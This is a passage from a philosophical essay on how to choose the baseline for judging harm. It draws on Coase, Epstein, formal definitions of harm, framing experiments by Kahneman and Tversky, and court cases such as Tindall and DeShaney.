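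The economist Ronald Coase had already challenged the idea that harm has a natural direction. His article "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) discusses a London confectioner who had used two mortars and pestles in his kitchen, one for more than 60 years and the other for more than 26. They caused his neighbour, a doctor, no trouble until the doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The noise and vibration then made it hard to examine patients, so the doctor sued, and he won in 1879.

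Coase argued that the problem was "of a reciprocal nature", because stopping the machinery to protect the doctor would harm the confectioner. He therefore thought it was a mistake to ask only how to stop the confectioner from harming the doctor, though that seems the obvious question. He argued that we have to decide which of the two may harm the other, and that we should try to avoid the more serious harm. In this case, more medical care would mean fewer sweets.

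Suppose the machinery is worth £300 a year to the confectioner and quiet is worth £200 a year to the doctor. If the doctor has the right to stop the machinery, the confectioner can pay him £250 a year to put up with it, and both will gain. If the doctor has no such right, he won't offer more than £200 for quiet, and the confectioner will refuse. The machinery runs in either case. Coase's result depends on the two bargaining without cost, which real neighbours seldom can, but it shows that we can work out the most valuable use of the two buildings without deciding who was interfering with whom.

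We can't use the same method to work out who should pay, because the answer depends on the default. If the default is a quiet consulting room, the £250 compensates the doctor for a loss. If it is a working kitchen, he has lost nothing and must either pay for quiet or go without.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein thought that ordinary causal language could answer this question. In "A Theory of Strict Liability" (1973), he described four ways in which one person causes harm to another: A hits B, A frightens B, A compels B to hit C, or A creates a dangerous condition that injures B. These relations aren't reciprocal. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the collision wouldn't have happened if the pedestrian had stayed at home, but the pedestrian didn't hit the driver. Epstein held that someone who causes harm in one of these ways is responsible for it unless they have a good defence. He later defended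 this view against a 1988 critique by Stephen Perry in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, arguing that a theory of strict liability can use a rigorous idea of causation without being illogical or unworkable.

Epstein's reply works well for the boulder blocking the road. If we forbid Bob to push it, he will die of the snakebite, so the losses are reciprocal, as Coase says. But Bob's push would kill Victor, while nothing Victor did would kill Bob. Coase was comparing losses and Epstein was identifying who acted on whom, so they can both be right. Norcross's argument has the same limit as Coase's. It concerns whether an act leaves someone worse off, which may depend on the conversational context even when it is clear who pushed the boulder.

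Epstein's patterns are less helpful when nobody hits anybody. Another of Coase's cases concerned a man whose chimneys worked well until his neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall, which made smoke blow back into his rooms whenever he lit a fire. The judges held that he had caused the trouble himself by lighting the fire. Coase replied that the wall and the fire had both caused it. We could say that the neighbours created a dangerous condition only if we think the man was entitled to the flow of air over their land. The confectioner's case is clearer in one respect, because the vibrations travelled from the kitchen to the consulting room.

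### Three definitions of harm

A formal definition of harm must specify the comparison it uses. Suppose we can measure how well off a person is. Let *a* be how well off they actually are after an event, *b* how well off they were before it, and *c* how well off they would have been without it.

On the counterfactual definition, the event harms the person if and only if *a* < *c*.

In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends a "historical baseline", on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. Zhou relies on uncontroversial judgments about what causes what, without adopting any particular theory of causation.

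Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a default utility *d*, a level of well-being that we stipulate in advance. An event harms the person if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. *a* < *d*.
2. The event, rather than some alternative to it, causes the person to end up at *a* rather than at some better level *a*′, so that *a* < *a*′.

There is a further condition for "strict harm", which is that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

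"Causes" has a technical meaning in the second condition. To find out whether an event caused an outcome, we replace the event with the alternative, but we may hold some other facts as they actually were. This deals with backup causes such as Baxter. If we hold fixed the fact that Baxter didn't fire and take away Sassan's shot, Victor lives, so Sassan's shot caused his death. If we also set the default as Victor's being alive, Sassan harmed him.

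In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a customer thinks about tipping a waiter and decides not to. Suppose the waiter has made $100 so far that evening, the tip would have been $20, and we measure how well off he is by his money. Then *a* and *b* are both 100, and *c* is 120. The customer harmed him on the counterfactual definition, because 100 is less than 120, but not on the historical definition, because the waiter has as much as before. On the third definition, it depends on *d*. Beckers and colleagues think 120 is a reasonable default in the United States, where waiters rely on tips and almost always get them, and 100 is reasonable in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

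The table adds two more of their stories. In the first, Barney has a painful disease, which we score as 0 if uncured, 1 if partly cured and 2 if fully cured. He takes pill A on Monday but skips pill B on Tuesday because he wrongly believes that pill A works best alone. Taking both would have cured him completely, while without pill A nothing would have helped. In the second, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring the driver. We score this injury as 0.5, no injury as 1, and the much worse injury from hitting the stationary car as 0.

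| Event | Before (*b*) | Actual (*a*) | Without it (*c*) | Default (*d*) | Counterfactual | Historical | Default utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip, where tips are customary | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| No tip, where nobody expects one | 100 | 100 | 120 | 100 | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Barney takes pill A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No harm | No harm | No harm |
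| Barney skips pill B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| The car hits the fence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | No harm | Harm | Harm, but not strict harm |

Only the third definition distinguishes between the two restaurants, and it does so only because we included the local custom in *d*. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. In another of their examples, a hospital's automated system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would have achieved. The hospital says that its system is more accurate overall, and that we should consider only outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. Under the definition, this is a disagreement about which default to use, and the definition doesn't settle it.

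The choice of alternatives can matter as much as the choice of *d*. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, hitting the fence was not a strict harm. But the driver claims that with a warning he could have swerved around the stationary car. If we add warning him to the car's options, and he is right, then the car strictly harmed him.

The historical definition also requires choices, even though what the waiter had before is a matter of record. Suppose the customer leaves $20 on the table and a thief takes it before the waiter comes back. The waiter has $100, just as he had before the customer paid, but most people would say that the thief harmed him. A defender of the definition could answer that the money became the waiter's when the customer put it down, but then the baseline depends partly on ownership. We also have to decide how far back "before" goes. If the waiter had $100 at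 nine o'clock, $120 at ten and $110 at eleven, then at eleven he is worse off than an hour earlier but better off than two hours earlier.

In *What it means to suffer harm*, Zhou answers critics who deny that becoming worse off is either necessary or sufficient for suffering harm. Zhou's definition of harming also concerns harm in some respect, so it lets us say that the fence harmed the driver even if hitting it was better for him overall. Unruh likewise finds the comparison with an earlier time more plausible than the counterfactual one, but makes it only one part of a hybrid view, which also holds that being badly off can itself be a harmed condition.

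The default-utility definition also has trouble with cases where someone will die whatever the agent does. Beckers and colleagues describe an officer who can order two soldiers to shoot a man. One soldier will obey, but the other is a spy who will do the opposite. The officer gives no order, so the spy shoots. If we imagine the order given and hold fixed that the loyal soldier didn't shoot, the man survives. The officer's silence therefore caused the man's death, and if being alive is the default, the officer harmed him. Beckers and colleagues accept that this sounds much less plausible than blaming an officer who gave the order. They suggest we might appeal to the moral difference between giving an order and not giving one, but set the problem aside because it affects theories of causation generally. That appeal would make norms part of the definition in a second place besides *d*.

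Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), use a default action instead of a default level of well-being. Suppose that Batman decides not to give Robin his golf clubs, and a thief then robs Robin, which the thief would not have dared to do if Robin had been holding a club. Batman had no duty to give the clubs away, so keeping them is the natural default action, and on this approach he did no harm. On Beckers and colleagues' definition he did harm Robin, because their default is that Robin isn't robbed. Beckers and colleagues reply that harm isn't the same as blame, and offer a case that the default-action approach handles badly. A doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to it. The doctor took the default action, yet clearly harmed the patient.

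### Can a purpose make one comparison correct?

A comparison can depend on our purpose without being arbitrary, because the purpose determines which comparison is right. If the waiter wants to know whether he can pay his rent, he should count the money he has, and he would be mistaken to include a customary tip he didn't get. If the restaurant's owner is wondering whether to introduce a service charge, he should estimate what the waiter would have earned with one. If we want to know whether the customer treated the waiter shabbily, we need to know the local custom.

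In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme similarly argues that situations raise questions about what is good for the person in them, and that only some of the possible acts are directly relevant to those questions. This comparison comes from the situation, whereas Norcross's appropriate alternative comes from a later conversation. So Thieme's account might explain why we don't expect an act to be a harm on Monday and not on Tuesday. But one situation can raise several questions. The confectioner's machinery raises the question of how to get the most value from two buildings, and also whether the doctor must pay for quiet. Economists may be able to answer the first question without a baseline, but courts have to choose one to answer the second.

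Whether Bob may leave Victor to the boulder is a harder question because it is a moral one, and Norcross says that our moral concerns help to determine the appropriate alternative. Someone who thinks Bob must stop the boulder will compare what happened with Victor's rescue, and say that Bob harmed Victor by driving on. Someone who thinks Bob may drive on will compare it with the boulder rolling down as before, and say that Bob did not harm him. Neither claim about harm can support the moral view it rests on, and any moral default risks the same circularity.

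Norcross can accept this, since he thinks we should judge Bob by comparing all his options directly. A defender of the doctrine needs a reason to prefer one comparison, and that reason can't already assume that Bob may drive on. Kamm's view that people have a stronger claim to what they have without others' help offers such a reason. On this view, we compare what happens to Victor with what would have happened to him without Bob's help in order to find out what was already Victor's, and neither the conversation nor Bob's expectations can change the answer.

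## Whether wording and moral opinion decide what people see as the default

If the default is what would have happened without Bob, people who know the facts about the boulder should agree on it, however anyone describes the case. But some experiments suggest that different wording, or a low opinion of the agent, can change people's judgments even when the facts stay the same.

### The disease problem

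The best-known experiment comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it in 1981. They asked people to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 people had these options:

- 200 people will be saved.
- There is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

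In this group, 72% chose the first option. Another 155 people read the same story with different options:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will die.

This time only 22% chose the first option. Yet both groups were choosing between the same outcomes, because if 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently.

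The result has held up well. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants in 36 groups and found an effect about half as large as the original. In a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, the philosopher Joshua Knobe contrasts framing with priming. Attempts to replicate priming findings, such as the finding that sitting at a dirty desk could change someone's moral judgments, failed badly.

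Kahneman and Tversky explained framing with prospect theory, which holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, while "die" suggests one at which they all live. Each further life gained or lost also matters a little less than the one before. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value *v* of gaining or losing an amount *x* from people's choices about money:

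*v*(gain of *x*) = *x*^0.88

*v*(loss of *x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

If we apply these formulas to lives and ignore the theory's adjustment to probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure option scores higher. In the other version, the certain loss of 400 people is worth about −439 and the gamble about −418, so the gamble scores higher.

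The factor of 2.25 makes losses weigh more than gains of the same size, but it doesn't cause this reversal. In the second version it multiplies the value of both options, so it can't change which is better. The disease problem therefore shows that people use different reference points, but it doesn't show that they care more about losing a life than about failing to save one.

It also does not show that the two groups disagreed about what would happen if nobody acted. Both had read that the disease was expected to kill 600 people, so both would presumably have given that number if asked how many would die without any programme. If the wording had changed their answers to that question, that would be much better evidence against an objective default.

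### Killing as a loss, letting die as a missed gain

Some philosophers think framing effects undermine the doctrine of doing and allowing. Tamara Horowitz's *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) argues that prospect theory can explain the intuitions that seem to support the doctrine.

Quinn used a pair of cases in which a rescuer is hurrying to save five people from drowning. In one, a sixth person is drowning elsewhere, and the rescuer can't get to both places in time. In the other, someone is trapped on the road, and the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over that person. Most people think the rescuer may leave the sixth person to drown but may not drive over the person on the road.

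Horowitz explains this by saying that we judge the two cases from different reference points. The person on the road is alive and in no danger, so we see their death as a loss. The drowning person is close to death, so we see rescuing them as a gain and leaving them as a missed gain. If we mind losses more than missed gains, we will object more to driving over the person on the road than to leaving the other person to drown, even if doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it.

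Separate evidence suggests that people mind losing something more than not getting it back. *The Doing/Allowing Distinction* (Colombo, 2018) describes a study in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people how much money they would want in exchange for losing a knee, and how much as compensation for not getting a lost knee back. People wanted more for losing a knee.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues more generally from framing effects that if we form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, we aren't justified in trusting them without further confirmation. Colombo illustrates this with someone who believes that their mother will land at Heathrow at five o'clock because she said so yesterday, but then realises that they had taken a powerful hallucinogenic drug that day. The belief may be true, but they ought to phone their father and check.

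Horowitz's explanation has an arithmetic problem. By the formulas above, saving five people is worth 5^0.88, or about 4.1, while killing one counts as a loss of 2.25, so under prospect theory, driving over the person on the road would be the better option. The theory could explain why people refuse only if a lost life counted more than 4.1 times as much as a saved one. If people would also refuse to kill one person to save a hundred, a lost life would have to count more than 57 times as much. People may well weigh lives differently from money, but Horowitz would need evidence that the difference is this large.

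Kamm objects that losing and missing a gain describe how someone ends up, while doing and allowing describe how an agent brought this about. An example in Colombo's thesis shows that the two distinctions can come apart:

| | Someone does it | Someone allows it |
|---|---|---|
| You lose an apple | They roll your apple down a hill | They don't stop your apple from rolling away |
| You miss getting an apple | They divert an apple that was rolling toward you | They don't divert a passing apple toward you |

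Researchers could test Horowitz's explanation by describing harms of all four kinds, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and asking people how bad each one is. If the answers differed between the rows but not between the columns, Horowitz would be right. If people also judged the harms in the left-hand column more harshly, losses and gains would not fully explain why doing harm seems worse.

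Kamm relies instead on a thought experiment, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone without protection. A driver is taking five people to hospital for antivenom, but a sixth person is blocking the road, and the driver can get there in time only by running that person over. All six are healthy now, so death would be a loss for any of them, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one to save the five.

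Horowitz could reply that the five will die without the antivenom, so we should treat getting it as a gain for them. That would save the explanation, but only by using what will happen to the five without the driver's help as the reference point, which is the comparison Kamm thinks we should make. We would then have to ask why people use that reference point, and one possible answer is that they are tracking what the snakes will do.

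Dreisbach (2012), in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, also argues against Horowitz that nobody has shown that prospect theory explains our intuitions in such cases better than moral principles do. Dreisbach thinks the theory focuses too much on the consequences of what we do, which is a reasonable complaint about a theory that assigns values only to outcomes. But the complaint doesn't answer Sinnott-Armstrong, who needs only the claim that our intuitions are unreliable, whatever explains them.

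### Can we correct for the wording?

Kamm thinks we can identify the correct baseline by asking what would happen without the agent's intervention. In the disease problem, everybody would die. The disease causes the deaths, so someone who chooses a programme under which 400 people die allows those deaths, whether the description uses "saved" or "die". Chappell had also thought that one of the two descriptions was objectively better.

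In *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, Colombo (2018) agrees with Kamm that the distinction between doing and allowing isn't just the distinction between losses and missed gains, but argues that framing can affect it. Colombo suggests that the wording changes how people classify the choice. In the first version, the sure option looks like doing good for 200 people while allowing 400 deaths as a side effect. In the second, it looks like doing harm to 400 people. People think doing harm is worse, so they gamble to avoid it.

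The existing results fit this interpretation as well as they fit the usual explanation. To test it, researchers would have to ask people in both groups whether picking the sure option would be killing anyone. If Colombo's hypothesis is right, people in the second group would say yes more often, and those who said yes would be more likely to gamble.

There are two reasons to doubt the moral explanation. The second version says that 400 people "will die", which doesn't suggest that the programme kills them. And Kahneman and Tversky had already found the same pattern in a 1979 study in which nobody could do harm. One group imagined being given 1,000 in Israeli currency, then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined being given 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance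 of losing 1,000. Only 31% took the certain loss. In both groups the safe choice left people with 1,500, and the gamble left them with either 1,000 or 2,000. If people reverse their choices in this way over money, we don't need a moral explanation of why they do it over lives.

Colombo's objection to Kamm doesn't depend on this hypothesis. To say that every option in the disease problem is a case of allowing harm, Kamm has to rely on an account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, on which doing harm means intruding on someone's body or possessions. But philosophers are supposed to build such accounts from intuitions about cases, so they can't use an account to decide which intuitions to keep.

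The objection is fair about the classification, but Kamm doesn't need an account of doing and allowing to know what the disease will do if nobody acts. Both versions of the story state that 600 people are expected to die, so anyone who finds the second more alarming can check the number. Philosophers also don't have to keep every intuition they start with. *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999), a reply to Horowitz, argues that the sceptical argument is wrong about the role of higher-order reflection on our first reactions to cases.

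### A rule of thumb

In a later paper, *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, Colombo (2024) treats the distinction between doing and allowing as a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging complicated situations quickly. When someone does harm, they have usually intended it, broken a norm or made a bad outcome much more likely, so the label "doing" is useful even if it has no moral importance of its own. Colombo thinks the rule works well in ordinary cases but can fail when a case is unfamiliar, is poorly described or sets one norm against another.

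The paper also proposes using a causal model by Christopher Hitchcock to calculate which label applies. Each variable has a default value, the one we would expect if nothing unusual happened. A causal network is self-contained if each variable in it that depends on others in the network takes its default value whenever those others do, with everything outside the network left as it actually was. On this proposal, an agent does harm if the harm depends on their behaviour within a self-contained network, and allows it if the network isn't self-contained.

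Suppose that a swimmer is in trouble and a lifeguard stays in the chair. Let *S* be 1 if the swimmer is in trouble, *J* be 1 if the lifeguard jumps in, and *D* be 1 if the swimmer drowns. Then

*D* = *S*(1 − *J*)

The actual value of *S* is 1, and the default value of *D* is 0, since we expect people to stay alive. If the lifeguard stays in the chair by default, then *J* is 0 and *D* is 1, which isn't its default value. The network connecting *J* to *D* is therefore not self-contained, and the lifeguard allows the death. But if lifeguards jump in by default, then *J* is 1 and *D* has its default value of 0. The network is then self-contained, so a lifeguard who stays in the chair does harm.

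The model explains precisely how two people could agree on all the physical facts and still classify the lifeguard differently. Colombo regards such disagreement as reasonable in difficult cases, because more than one choice of default is legitimate. But the case of a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is familiar and well described. Nearly everyone expects lifeguards to jump in, yet it still seems more accurate to say that this one let the swimmer drown.

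Bob's two cases are a problem for the claim that the distinction matters only as a rule of thumb. In both, Bob has the same reason for what he does and knows that Victor will die. If "doing" were only a sign of bad intentions or likely harm, people ought to stop caring about it once they learned that the intentions and the likely harm were the same in both cases. A defender of the claim could say that Bob breaks a norm only when he pushes the boulder, but that norm is the one that makes doing harm harder to justify than allowing it.

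### Do experts do better?

Philosophers have sometimes hoped that training and careful thought would protect them from framing effects. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two stories about disasters, a disease expected to kill 800 people and a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. One story described the options by how many people would be saved and the other by how many would die.

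In the first story they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% when the options mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. So the philosophers were no less affected by the wording, even though 62% of them said they were already familiar with framing effects or loss aversion.

Half the participants were told to reflect, consider other ways of describing each case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the others, but the framing effect didn't shrink. It was no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on framing, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion.

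One possible defence, from the psychologist David Mandel, is that people take the numbers in "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 200" and "at least 400". They would then be right to choose the first option over a gamble, and to gamble rather than accept the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, people should respond to the same wording in the same way whether they read it first or second. But answers to the second story moved toward the answers people gave when the other wording came first. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

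The same participants judged versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track, and in Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. The two acts got the same moral rating from 24% of participants when Switch came first and from 45% when Push came first. Philosophers, including those who specialised in ethics, also showed order effects.

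These results count against treating a philosopher's intuition as an expert measurement. They are weaker evidence about the default, because the participants rated how good or bad each act was, and nobody asked them where the boxcar was heading. Reading about the hiker first can't have made anyone think that the boxcar was already on the side track. The results would tell us more about the default if changing the order or wording of the stories led people to say that Bob merely allowed Victor's death when he pushed the boulder.

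The study closest to this question found that wording had only a modest effect. According to Colombo, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill described the choice of whether to switch the trolley either as killing people or as saving them, and asked participants how strongly they agreed with each option. Participants agreed more strongly with almost any statement that used "save". But they thought it permissible to throw the switch under both wordings, so the wording affected their confidence more than their conclusion.

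Knobe's 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog explains the disease problem better than the idea that people's judgments drift with every small influence. He reports firm intuitions that the sure option is right in the first version, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the right answer can't differ between the two. These three intuitions can't all be true, but each is stable. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after we know it is one. The comparison fits the finding that reflection didn't help the philosophers, since looking at an illusion for another 15 seconds doesn't remove it either. We can check the disease problem by counting the survivors, as we check an illusion by measuring the lines.

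### When moral opinion changes the label

When people's disapproval of someone affects whether they say that person did harm or allowed it, the effect is harder to explain away. Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found such an effect in 2008. In one of their stories, a doctor disconnects the respirator of an unconscious homeless man who can't live longer than two weeks, and the man dies. Some participants read that the doctor wanted to let the man die with dignity, and others that the doctor thought him a worthless drain on the hospital's resources. Those who read about the contemptuous doctor were more inclined to say that the doctor ended the man's life, and the others to say that the doctor allowed it to end.

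The doctor's motive does not change who owned the respirator, any physical process, or what would have happened without the doctor, so accounts of the default that rely on these things cannot justify the change of label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing whether an agent did or allowed harm with whether the agent intended it or behaved badly. This experiment suggests that people do confuse them.

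David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) found something similar when they asked 184 medical students and professionals and 122 other people about doctors and dying patients. If the patient wanted to die, participants tended to treat the illness as the cause of death and to say that the doctor allowed the patient's life to end. If the patient didn't want to die, they tended to treat the doctor's behaviour as the cause and to say that the doctor ended the patient's life. Consent affected these judgements both when the doctor withheld treatment and when the doctor gave a lethal injection.

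Unlike motive, consent can change what a doctor owes a patient. Someone who thinks entitlements set the default could say that a patient who wants treatment has a claim to it, so a doctor who withholds it takes away something that was already the patient's. But this doesn't explain the results for the injection, because the drug stops the patient's heart whether or not the patient agreed to it. On Woollard's account, the doctor does harm in both cases, if death is a harm to the patient. It seems more likely that people are reluctant to use a word that sounds like an accusation when they don't want to accuse anyone.

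An experiment could test whether moral opinion affects what people see as the default or only their choice of words. Participants would read about either the compassionate or the contemptuous doctor, then estimate how long the homeless man would have lived if the doctor had not come to work that day. If both groups gave the same answer, they would agree about the default and differ only over what to call the doctor's behaviour. If those who read about the contemptuous doctor gave a longer estimate, their disapproval would have changed what they took to be the normal course of events, which would lend some support to Dennett's view that the default depends on the observer.

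Non-moral judgments also influence moral ones. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that people first judge what an agent caused and intended, and that these judgments make harmful actions seem worse than harmful omissions. This is compatible with the 2008 experiment, because people's view of what an agent did can shape their moral judgment even if their moral opinions sometimes affect that view.

There is fairly good evidence that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between judgments of actions and omissions. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive results.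 The difference also seemed to depend on whether the agent's role made them responsible for the outcome, though there were too few studies to be sure.

Calling this tendency a bias assumes that the difference between actions and omissions doesn't matter morally, and the average can't show that. Someone who accepts the doctrine would also expect people to judge many harmful actions more harshly than omissions, because most harmful actions are cases of doing harm. To separate the distinction between acting and omitting from the one between doing and allowing, researchers would need more cases like the actor who spoils a play by staying at home and the man who cancels a payment by telephone. People who judged the telephone call as harshly as stealing the village's money would be responding to movement, while people who judged it like never sending the money would be comparing what happened with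 some default.

The size of the difference also seems to depend on what people are thinking about. Bartels (2008) reports that responses based on moral rules are weaker when the context directs people's attention to consequences. But someone who decides that saving more lives matters more than not killing can still have the same view of who would be doing the killing.

The 2014 experiments by Barry, Øverland and Matthew Lindauer come closest to testing the default itself, and they support a separate category of enabling harm. In the story of Sue and the cart, people agreed about pushing the cart toward Bill and about failing to block it, but not about removing the rock that would have stopped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such a finding can settle how philosophers should classify these cases, since common reactions to particular cases may be mistaken.

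Where people agree and disagree about the default is informative even if the labels they use are not. When Sue pushes a cart that was standing still, Bill was safe beforehand on any reasonable comparison, and when she fails to block a rolling one, he was already in danger. But when she removes the rock, "the way things were going" could mean either that the cart was rolling toward Bill or that it was going to stop before it reached him. If only wording and moral opinion produced people's judgments, they would have no reason to agree about the first two cases and disagree about the third. We would expect that pattern if people were responding to facts about the cart and the rock, and those facts supported one default in each of the first two cases and two in the third.

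## How courts choose the default in law

Suppose Bill survives and sues Sue for taking away the rock. A philosopher can say that the facts support two defaults, but a judge has to choose one to decide whether Sue must pay. The judges in the case of Coase's confectioner and doctor faced a similar choice. If courts can stipulate a default, apply it consistently and give good reasons for it, perhaps nobody needs a default that exists independently of us.

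### Black ice

At about 4:30 a.m. on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall's car skidded on black ice on an English country road and rolled into a ditch. Kendall, a former road gritter, knew how dangerous the ice was. He waved to warn passing drivers, then phoned the police. Three officers came, put out a "police slow" sign, swept up the debris and asked for a gritter, but did not say it was urgent. After Kendall had left in an ambulance, the officers picked up their sign and drove away, leaving the ice untreated. About twenty minutes later, another driver skidded on it and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

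Tindall's widow sued the police for negligence. She argued that if they had never come, Kendall would have kept warning drivers, so the police had left the road more dangerous than it would have been without them. The police asked the courts to dismiss the claim before trial, so the judges had to assume her allegations were true.

In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), five judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected a negligence claim against the police. English law generally makes people liable for carelessly making matters worse, but not for failing to confer a benefit, which includes failing to protect someone from harm. The judges relied on this distinction and found it more illuminating than the one between acts and omissions. The same principles apply to a police force as to a passer-by.

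The judges acknowledged that "worse" requires a baseline and that choosing one can be difficult. They concluded from earlier cases that the comparison should be with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity behind the claim. This resembles the philosophers' absence tests, except that we imagine the absence of an activity instead of a person. It therefore avoids some of the counterexamples to those tests, such as the king whose brother would have had the throne if the king had never existed.

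Asking what would have happened if the person had never been involved also helps with some omissions. Suppose a driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls down and hits another. The driver's mistake was an omission, but if they had never driven there, no car would have rolled, so the judges class this as making matters worse. We could explain Foot's absent actor in the same way, because if he had never agreed to appear, the company would have found someone else.

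Two earlier cases show how the comparison works. In the first, decided by the House of Lords in 1940, a high tide had broken a sea wall and flooded the land behind it, and a public authority took 178 days over repairs that should have taken 14. The authority owed the landowners nothing, because their land would have stayed under water at least as long if the authority had never come. In the second, firefighters at a burning building in Hampshire turned off the sprinklers, and the fire destroyed the building. The fire brigade had to pay, because the sprinklers had been holding the fire back.

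The judges in the Hampshire case also decided how to handle uncertainty about what would have happened otherwise. They required the brigade to show that the building would have burned down without its help, and it couldn't. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by stipulating what would have happened, but courts need a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Why the widow lost

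By this standard, the widow's argument looks strong. The UK Supreme Court accepted that the arrival of the police had caused Kendall to stop warning drivers, and that driving off a rescuer is no different in principle from turning off a sprinkler. It also said that an earlier court had made a mistake about this in a case where the coastguard sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area while a party of canoeists was in trouble at sea. Four children later died. The earlier judge had thought it artificial to distinguish between the coastguard misdirecting the navy's rescuers and misdirecting its own. The Supreme Court disagreed because the navy was an independent rescuer, so the coastguard had arguably made the victims worse off.

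The widow lost because nothing suggested that the officers knew, or should have known, that Kendall had been trying to protect other drivers. People are liable for deterring a rescuer only if they could reasonably have foreseen that they would do so. The judges assumed that Kendall had told the call handler about trying to flag down a van, but an injured man might do that to get help for himself. As far as the officers were concerned, he was "a victim, not a rescuer".

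So expectations mattered, but they didn't set the default. To decide whether the police had displaced a rescuer, the judges asked what Kendall would have done, even though he had kept his intentions to himself. They then asked what the police could have foreseen, to decide whether the police owed anyone compensation. Similarly, Bob's mistaken belief that the boulder was about to roll by itself affects how much we should blame him, not whether he did harm.

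The sign raises a different problem. It had stood on the side of the road along which the second driver later came, and by removing it, the officers left drivers with less warning than they had a minute before. But the judges compared this with what would have happened if the officers had never come. There would have been no sign in that case either, so by that comparison removing it made nothing worse. The House of Lords had reasoned similarly about a highway authority that had painted "slow" on a road and then let the word wear away.

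This seems right about the sign, but the comparison can't be the whole reason. Suppose an officer pulls a drowning man out of a river, takes a dislike to him and throws him back. The man is no worse off than if the officer had never come, yet the officer has killed him. A court would surely treat the throw as a new activity and compare it with leaving the man on the bank. But then we need to explain why picking up the sign wasn't a new activity too. The natural answer is that the sign belonged to the police and worked only while they left it there, whereas the man on the bank needed nothing more from anyone. These are close to McMahan's reasons for classing some withdrawals of aid as letting die, and we use them to choose the comparison before we make it.

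### A child sent home

The U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a Wisconsin boy whom officials had taken to safety and then returned to his father. In January 1983, doctors found multiple bruises on Joshua, and the county's social services department obtained a court order that placed him in the hospital's custody. Three days later, a team of officials and medical staff decided that there was too little evidence of abuse to keep him, and the court sent him home. Hospital staff reported suspicious injuries twice more that year, and a caseworker recorded others on her visits, but the department did not remove him. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage.

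Joshua and his mother sued the department and several of its staff under the Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. They lost by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that this clause limits what a state may do to people, and does not require it to protect them from one another. A state must look after prisoners, because locking them up prevents them from looking after themselves. But Joshua suffered his injuries in his father's custody. Rehnquist also held that sending Joshua home after the three days in hospital left him no worse off than if the state had never acted.

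The officer who throws the drowning man back could say the same, so we need a reason to accept it from the county. One difference is that the officials thought the evidence against the father was too weak, while nobody could think the river was safe. That might excuse the officials, but it doesn't settle whether to compare Joshua's return with his staying in hospital or with his never having gone there.

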